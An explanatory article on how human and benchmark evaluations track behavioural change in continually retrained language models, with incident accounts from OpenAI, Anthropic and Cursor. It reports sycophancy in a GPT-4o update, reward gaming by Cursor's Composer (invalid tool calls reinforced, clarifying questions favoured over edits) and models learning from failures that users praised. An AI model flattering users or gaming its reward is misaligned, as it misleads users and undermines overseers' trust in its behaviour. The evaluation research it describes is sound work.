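# Human evaluation of continually retrained models: tracking behaviour across successive updates

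## How released models change and how people judge them

Human evaluation of continually retrained models means having people judge an AI model's answers repeatedly as its developer changes it, to learn whether its behaviour has changed and whether it has improved. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies keep altering these models after release, often under the same name, so a judgement made in March may describe a version that is no longer available by June.

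A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its neural network acts on the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, equates learning with a change in these numbers. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot learns nothing from a conversation, because even praise from a user leaves its weights unchanged. Some products do recall a user's name or read an uploaded file, but, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explained in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), this only adds text to the model's input and does not change the weights. According to the Initiative, developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The evaluation then remains valid until the next update.

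An update is any change to a released model, such as retraining, or to how its provider serves it, that can alter its answers. A version, or checkpoint, is a fixed state of the weights between two rounds of training, and a frozen model is a version that somebody keeps unchanged. Behavioural drift is a change across updates, for better or worse, in how a model tends to answer. A regression is drift for the worse on something the earlier version did acceptably.

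### What goes into an update

Developers train a base model on a large amount of text, then shape its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. First, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

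A reward signal is anything that yields a rating for a response. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published description of intended behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weighting of these signals matters as much as which signals are used. If we assume for simplicity that the total reward is a weighted sum, adding a new signal reduces the old signals' share of the total even when their weights stay the same. This affects every kind of prompt, including kinds that nobody had in mind when adding the signal.

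OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had received five major updates since its launch a year earlier, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate that model for launch. Adjustments that help individually can do harm together, and only evaluating the combined model can reveal this. Ten adjustments need ten separate tests, but they form 45 pairs that could interact. OpenAI suspected such an interaction behind a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

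### Three changes that look alike from outside

A user may find a chatbot curter on Tuesday than on Monday for any of three reasons. The provider may have retrained the model's weights. It may have made a serving change, which leaves the weights alone but alters the settings, software, hardware or system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Or the user may be calling the model by an alias, and the provider may have pointed that name to a new version.

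Changes to how a model is served can greatly affect its behaviour. Before OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it toned down the newer version's flattery by editing only the system prompt. Some serving changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model, and a fault that inserted stray characters into its output. Users who saw these problems could reasonably have concluded that the model had got worse, even though it had not been retrained.

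A program that requests a model by an alias such as "gpt-4o" gets whatever OpenAI currently serves under that name, while a program that requests "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" gets one dated version (*LLM Code Smells*, 2026). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers they examined, two published a central list showing which dated version each alias stood for. Seven of the nine also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version was answering in it. Evaluators who use these chatbots therefore cannot tell exactly which version they have judged.

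A dated name helps identify a model, but the model served under that name can still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that hosted models assigned to candidate next tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for sudden shifts. Between June and December 2025, it detected one change in gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure and three in a dated DeepSeek model on the hosting service Fireworks. The method may be too sensitive for tracking behaviour. At another host, the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text. Such monitoring can detect a change, but people have to judge whether it leaves users better or worse off.

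### Retraining on live use

Most developers retrain their models weeks or months apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut the interval to hours. This is continual retraining in the full sense, because the company repeatedly deploys a model, collects data from its use and trains it again.

Its first system of this kind was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action and shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at over 400 million requests a day, each a chance to learn what users accept and reject. His simplified reward shows the mechanism. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

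0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Training on this reward therefore favours suggestions above that threshold and silence below it. The mathematics also explains the hurry. The training step works properly only on suggestions that the current version produced, and once the weights have moved, yesterday's data belong to a superseded version. Cursor must deploy the new one to get fresh data, and Jain gave 1.5 to 2 hours for rolling out a checkpoint and collecting what the next step needs.

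The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and traffic was constant, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer bad ones, which makes it easier to concentrate. The higher accept rate is not evidence that the suggestions themselves improved, because the new model made them on a different set of occasions.

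Cursor later began retraining Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on user interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The company also reported an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others the old. Edits by Composer 1.5 survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Response time also fell by 10.3%, and people may complain less about a faster assistant even if its code is no better.

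Two faults that Cursor found in production show how this kind of retraining can follow the reward without producing the behaviour the engineers intended. The engineers had at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer was therefore never penalised for an invalid call on a hard task, and training reinforced such calls. Later, the reward came to favour clarifying questions over risky edits, because Composer could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor's monitoring caught the problem.

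The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and illustrated the prospect with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept and reject its suggestions. Jain had described something close to this assistant four months earlier. However, each Cursor checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, and in principle one could freeze and examine it. In practice, with a new checkpoint every five hours, a panel that needs a week to reach a verdict would be judging a version about 33 releases old.

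Other models are updated more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 versions of a Meta model that plays invented characters. Eight were released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and refined on users' conversations. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes going further by repeatedly extracting reusable lessons from a model's deployment, training them into its weights and redeploying it.

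### Forms of human verdict

An evaluator is anyone who judges a model's answers, whether a paid rater, an expert tester or a user casting a vote. Evaluators can give their verdicts in several forms, which provide different information.

An absolute verdict, such as "4 out of 5" or "both are bad", judges an answer against a standard in the evaluator's mind. It can also be a plain yes or no. Nie and colleagues always asked their annotators whether a response was a false refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern, which were the most common failures they saw. Absolute verdicts give a level, which is what a manager wants to plot from month to month, but the units of that level exist only in people's minds.

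With a relative verdict the evaluator sees two answers side by side and chooses the better. Meta's annotators did this too, and the team fitted their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that gives each answer a score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference alone:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give each version a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-unit lead gives the higher-scoring version a chance of about 73%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so relative judgments can show that a new version beats the old one, but not whether either is good.

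Free-text reports by expert testers are slower and harder to add up, but they let a tester report a fault that the questionnaire didn't cover. OpenAI has experienced model designers spend considerable time with each new model before launch, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". Microsoft has taken a similar approach in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes a preview feature that lets experts rate and comment on the recorded steps of an AI agent.

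Millions of users also judge released models, mostly without being asked, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or simply carrying on. Nie and colleagues experimented with five such signals, including a "love" reaction and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, and found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. The people who click are self-selected, choose their own prompts, and may not know whether the answer was right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on attempts that a judge had accepted. In one variant, the judge based its decisions on users' reactions. When those users could not see whether the model had completed their task, 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which they had thanked it. The users were simulated, so the figure is little evidence of how often real users would thank a model for a failure,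 but real users' reactions also can't contain information the users don't have.

### One score, four unknowns

Suppose a company asks people every month to rate its assistant on a five-point scale, and the average falls from 4.2 to 4.0 after an update. It is tempting to blame the update. But the average at time *t* has four ingredients:

**observed score = model quality + evaluator standard + difficulty of the prompts + chance**

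or, in symbols, *Yₜ* = *Qₜ* + *Sₜ* + *Dₜ* + *εₜ*. Here *Q* is the score that the current version would earn from a fixed panel on a fixed set of prompts. *S* is positive when this month's evaluators are more generous than that panel and negative when they are stricter. *D* is what easier prompts add or harder ones take away, and *ε* is luck: which evaluators turned up, and which of its many possible answers the model happened to produce.

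Any of the four can account for the missing 0.2 by itself.

- **Quality.** The update spoils one answer in ten, and each spoiled answer loses two points.
- **Standard.** The model answers exactly as before, but evaluators have grown used to good answers, and one rating in five comes out a point lower.
- **Difficulty.** Easy prompts average 4.4 and hard ones 3.4, in both months. The share of hard prompts rises from 20% to 40%, and the overall average drops from 4.2 to 4.0.
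- **Chance.** With 100 independent ratings a month and a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of about 0.14. A fall of 0.2 or more would then turn up about 8% of the time with nothing changed at all.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data give only one number, the change in *Y*, but the explanation has four parts, so infinitely many combinations fit equally well. More ratings do not solve it. Ten thousand a month would cut the standard error to about 0.014 and nearly rule out chance, but would not help separate the other three explanations. A steady score can also hide changes. If a model improves by 0.3 while evaluators become 0.3 stricter, the score stays the same. User adaptation can instead raise the score with no improvement in the weights, because people learn to write prompts that are easier for the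 model to answer well.

Having one person compare the old and new versions' answers to the same prompt removes part of the difficulty. The person's general severity and the difficulty of the prompt affect how both answers are judged, so their effects largely cancel out. Changes in the person's taste can still alter the result. An evaluator who has come to dislike long answers, for example, may reverse an earlier choice between the same two texts.

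## Why a stable benchmark score can hide changed behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a program usually marks by a fixed rule. Running the same benchmark on every version keeps the prompts and the marking standard constant. But developers mostly report the result as a single average, which can barely move even when the model's behaviour changes a good deal.

### The arithmetic of a hidden regression

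Suppose the old version of a model passes 800 of 1,000 test prompts. The new version fails 60 of those 800 and passes 80 that the old version failed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 740 | 60 |
| **Old version fails** | 80 | 120 |

The score rises from 800 to 820, which looks like a modest improvement. Yet 7.5% of what used to work has broken. Each of those 60 prompts is a negative flip, an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The 80 repaired prompts are positive flips, and

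**change in score = positive flips − negative flips.**

The total scores of two versions show the net change but reveal little about how many items changed result. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a rise from 800 to 820 passes could mean that the new version fixed 20 failures and broke nothing. It could also mean that the new version fixed all 200 old failures and broke 180 old successes, or 22.5% of them. Counting these changes requires both versions' results for each item.

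Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the negative flips by all items, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the old version's successes, which gives 7.5%. The second figure better reflects what existing users experience, because they rely on tasks that already work. If tasks break independently at that rate, a user who relies on ten of them has a 54% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.925¹⁰), even though the update raised the score.

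In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) hired crowd workers to make decisions with an AI's advice. The workers gradually learned when the AI went wrong, and then the researchers updated it. When the updated AI was more accurate but made errors in new places, the human and the AI together did worse than before until the workers had learned its new weaknesses. Updates that added no such errors improved the team's results. Yan and colleagues, working on computer vision, then developed a measure of negative flips, the cases an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, that engineers could try to reduce in training. *ELODI* (2022) presents a later method for reducing negative flips and reports that they include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence as well as borderline cases. Users are likely to see such confident mistakes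 as a step backwards, regardless of the average score.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions concerns models that are now history. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. The final version of their paper gives these results for GPT-4:

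| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

On the medical questions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Some of those answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. If none did, 8.2% of the questions were negative flips and 4.0% were positive flips. So the update turned between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers from right to wrong, and the drop in accuracy gives only the lower limit.

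A few answers would have changed even without an update, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Chen and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. The March version gave different answers on different runs for 2.8% of the questions and the June version for 7.0%, while 27% of the opinions changed between the two versions. Most such studies are less careful, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) objects that neither this study nor its successors report the smallest change they could have detected.

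### Lost ability or changed habits

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, 500 in all, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on that test. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. They took this to mean that both versions were guessing and that the update had changed only which answer the model guessed.

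The objection rests on a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model acquires its abilities mainly in the long first stage of training, which developers rarely repeat. Post-training is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which abilities the model displays for a given prompt. An update can therefore lower a test score without removing the ability being tested. The code results fit this explanation well. The June version had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which stopped them from running as delivered. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 18 points higher than the earlier version instead of 42 points lower.

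The prime-number results are less clear-cut. The final version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The June version nearly did this, answering "composite" 98.7% of the time. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the researchers asked both versions for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. This reduced the gap between the versions from 33 points to 8.6, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to follow the step-by-step instruction.

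But the March version's 84% doesn't look like guessing either. The findings probably differ because the critics chose hard composites, with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than half of those random composites are even, and the March version could recognise an even number. Both findings can be right, because a model's measured ability to identify primes depends heavily on which numbers are in the test.

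Evaluators can address this by marking twice. Marking the answer exactly as delivered shows what will happen to a user or program that relies on it. Marking again after removing superficial differences, or after rewording the prompt, shows whether the model still has the ability. Developers need the second result to know what to repair, but users care about the first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an ability's survival is little comfort to users who must find new prompts to reach it. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made the same point to Scientific American, saying that people learn how to get what they want from a model and then it changes.

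A human panel might also have missed the code fault, because someone reading the program in a chat window could have found the formatting helpful. The fault showed up because the marking rule was as strict as the software that would use the code. On another test, GPT-4's compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter. Many computer programs would fail because of the capital letter, though most people would not notice it.

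### Audits since 2023

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four openly published model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three wordings of the prompt. That made 180 evaluations and about 36,000 item decisions, all marked by a program. From one generation to the next, a benchmark score moved up or down by an average of 8.00 points, compared with 2.22 in their simulation of unchanged models.

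Of the 40 changes, 19 were falls. Unchanged models would also show falls about half the time, so this does not prove decline, but it does count against the assumption that each new generation is better on every measure. An average across benchmarks can also hide changes in individual scores. Between the first and second generations of Gemma, the unweighted average of the five benchmarks rose only from 51.8 to 52.6. Within that average, the truthfulness score fell by 9.6 points and one of the safety scores rose by 13.6.

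The audit covers only small models, which changed in size and design as well as training. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard variants, and the program cut answers off at 64 tokens. A model generation that wrote longer answers could have lost marks because they were cut off before the conclusion, which would again be a change of habit. The researchers also kept only totals, so nobody can count the negative flips in their data.

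Sheng and Lu counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. They studied updates to open models of seven to nine billion weights, using questions that a program could mark by matching an answer or running a test. In the five updates that they treat as ordinary successions, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 points, but every update still produced negative flips. On one set of coding problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those.

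They mainly asked whether anyone could predict which items would break. They tried several signals, such as how confident the new version was in its answer and how far the update had shifted the word probabilities. No signal was best in every case. On one large multiple-choice benchmark, the new version's low confidence predicted breakage well when the test was limited to questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. Given one broken item and one intact item, choosing the one with lower confidence identified the broken item 82% to 85% of the time. Across all the questions, that figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. On harder mathematics and on code, shifts in the probabilities more often added useful information, though not for every update.

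On multiple-choice questions, the fragile items were largely the ones the old version found difficult. On one of the two coding sets, however, the old version's uncertainty predicted which items were fragile little better than chance, and for two of the updates it did worse than chance. An evaluator therefore can't safely test only the items that look vulnerable, and has to rerun everything that matters or a random sample of it.

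These studies compare versions with different names, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a large change behind a single name. The study examined how ChatGPT responds to a user who is drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. A second language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from each of 14 opening messages. The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with those that an existing benchmark had obtained in mid-August through the same alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, the helpful behaviour was clearly ahead.

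An automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, produced the marks for both months. GPT-4o's marks stayed roughly level over the same two periods, so a change in ChatGPT-5 itself is a much likelier explanation than a change in the judge or the simulated user. A plausible cause is an update of 3 October, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as intended to make ChatGPT's default model respond better to people in distress. Kirgis and colleagues do not make this connection, and their tests are too close to that date to settle it. If the update did cause the reversal, the change was a deliberate improvement, but it still made the August result out of date within eight weeks.

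*Changing Tunes* (2026) found slower changes by putting 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral, with a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases. They also became more hedged. A benchmark that checks facts would miss the hedging, because a correct answer is still correct when it is heavily qualified.

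### What a marking rule leaves out

A benchmark's scoring doesn't capture everything that changes in an update. Chen and colleagues labelled the answers to their sensitive questions by hand, because they found it hard to automate the judgement of whether an answer was direct. By these labels, GPT-4 refused more often in June than in March. Its refusals also changed, from a long explanation of why it would not help to a one-line apology. Both count as refusals, but a person who had asked in good faith would find the apology evasive or rude.

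Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade each of their own conversations. The assistants also wrote notes, which covered more than the eight behaviours on the grading form. One noticed that ChatGPT-5 would open with a short phrase that seemed to endorse a false claim before correcting it. Another at first thought a reply's elaborate language supported the user's delusion, but on rereading saw that it kept repeating the same content. Counting only corrections would have given the first reply a good score without recording the flattery that came before the correction.

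Long conversations can reveal faults that single answers don't. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 directed the user to outside help about equally often over a whole conversation. GPT-4o did so mostly early on, peaking at the fourth turn and then declining, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. For someone whose state is getting worse, this timing matters more than the total. One assistant described GPT-4o as calming the user for several turns and then rapidly making things worse after about the seventh, which a five-turn test would have missed.

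Automated methods can also measure these things. The automated judge reached the same main conclusions as the assistants, and a developer who knows that early good behaviour may decay can write a rule to check for it. But people are needed to notice a fault that nobody has yet thought to put on the form. Human graders also disagree with each other. The correlation between the two assistants' grades was 0.68 for referrals to outside help, which are easy to recognise, but only 0.21 for flattery.

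### The case for the fixed benchmark

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Almost every change described above came to light because somebody reran a fixed set of questions, and such reruns are cheap enough to repeat on a scale that no human panel could approach. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign and collected more than 16 million responses.

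Frequent reruns also show when behaviour is barely changing. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score the same items and measured how the difference between two scores varied with the number of days between them. For presidential actions, the average difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap increased from one day to 25. The exception was Mistral, whose average difference reached 1.0 after a change of system, compared with 0.46 to 0.62 for models from Google and Anthropic. The rerun therefore detected a real change without any human grader. The average still hid larger shifts in individual scores, as a quarter of the actions moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points.

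Much of the problem lies in how people use benchmarks. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues complain in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that the literature on bias still relies heavily on testing a single version once. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants researchers to question models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics, partly because nobody can find out later what a model would have answered last month. If researchers also store every answer, they can count negative flips with almost no extra work, and human evaluators can start with the answers that changed.

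A benchmark detects only changes that affect how its marking rule scores the answers to its questions, however often it is run. It also may not test the product people use. Most automated tests call a model through its API, the connection that programs use, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o displayed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour there as in the chat interface. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction would convert between API and chat results. To test the chat interface, the team's research assistants had to copy and paste each message by hand.

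## Three incidents in which people noticed what tests missed

Between April 2025 and April 2026, users complained on three occasions that ChatGPT or Claude had got worse while the developer's tests showed little or nothing wrong. Each time, the developer found faults and published an account of them. These accounts are unusually informative because outsiders seldom learn what a company's internal checks showed before a release. But they are the companies' own versions of events, and journalists' reporting contradicts one on an important point.

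### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before updating ChatGPT. Offline evaluations scored the new version on stored prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also checked how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide. In "vibe checks", expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns.

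In April 2025 the offline scores generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers had made many candidate versions and picked the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to try on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off.

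Users and expert testers gave conflicting evidence about the model. The A/B test measured whether users liked its answers and wanted to return, and the results were favourable. The few expert testers compared its behaviour with OpenAI's published description of how its models should act, which discourages flattery, and they were uneasy. OpenAI had to choose between the two and followed the A/B test results.

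The accounts differ on whether the specialists had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the behaviour "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the field's term for flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. If the specialists had only a vague impression, OpenAI needed a better questionnaire, but if they named the fault and managers overruled them, it needed a different way of making decisions.

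OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon posted many examples of the chatbot's overeager tone on social media, Fortune reported. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the fault and five to remove it.

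The update changed several things, including how ChatGPT used memory and fresh data. The change that drew the most attention was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it is correct or because it pleases them. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

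A small shift in weighting can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose the older signals rate a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data rate the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the thumbs data have weight *w* and the older signals have weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer earns more in total when

0.3*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* > 0.4.

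At a weight of 0.35, training still favours candour. At 0.45 it favours flattery, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be hard to do. If the employees' account is right, HH also did well on daily return, a longer-term measure than a click. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them, and a count of visits doesn't show which.

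The rollback also did not return ChatGPT to a version without the fault. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Evaluators who compare each version only with the one before it can miss such gradual drift, because each change may look small.

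The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, we can't judge from one correct warning how much weight their unease deserves. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticise, because OpenAI was already researching the problem and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

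### Claude, August to September 2025

The new GPT-4o's flattery was visible in almost any conversation, but the faults in Anthropic's Claude models a few months later were intermittent and at first affected only a minority of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces these faults to the infrastructure that serves the models rather than to retraining.

| Fault | Began | Main fixes | Possible effect |
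|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
| A wrong setting corrupted text generation | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code |
| New token-selection code exposed a compiler fault | 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

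The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how its engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic had opened an investigation by late August and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

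A benchmark could miss such a fault partly because the average score changes so little. If a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to fail, the average score drops by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by only 1.6 points when 16% are. A single run of 1,000 questions on a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A run of that size would not have revealed the early fault, and the drop at its peak could have been mistaken for chance variation.

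Test conditions also add noise to the results. In a separate experiment, Anthropic ran one model on the same command-line tasks under six different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under the strictest limits, compared with 0.5% with no limits. Variation of that size can easily hide a problem that affects fewer than one request in a hundred.

Anthropic gave further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show no harm. The company was not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems where the routing error occurred. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

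The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, then draws one at random from the most likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find those tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until Anthropic removed it in August, when its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault could also appear or vanish depending on whether debugging tools were on, so engineers who repeated a user's failed prompt might get a good answer.

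Complaints are a noisy measure too. If a company normally gets 100 a day and they arrive independently, chance alone moves the daily count by about ten up or down, so five extra complaints would attract no attention. The routing made the pattern more confusing, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there as well. If 1,000 users each send 100 requests, an error rate of 0.8% gives 800 bad requests. Spread at random, these would reach about 55% of the users, mostly once or twice. In the most extreme concentration, eight users would get only bad requests and the other 992 would get none. Claude's users fell between these extremes. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw normal performance, so users could honestly give conflicting reports.

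Users' reports became more useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. After rolling back the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled the code back there too. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault on that model.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, the problem was in Claude Code itself. Claude Code is a harness, meaning software that gives a Claude model instructions, keeps the history of a session and lets the model read files and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes complaints about the tool's quality to three changes in the harness.

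On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting from high to medium. At high effort the model reasons for longer before it answers, and some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

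On 26 March, Anthropic released a change intended to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a user had been away for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once. A programming error made it do so again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. The error probably also used up their allowances faster. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

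The error had passed human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which would never happen in a test that runs without a break. Two unrelated internal changes also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

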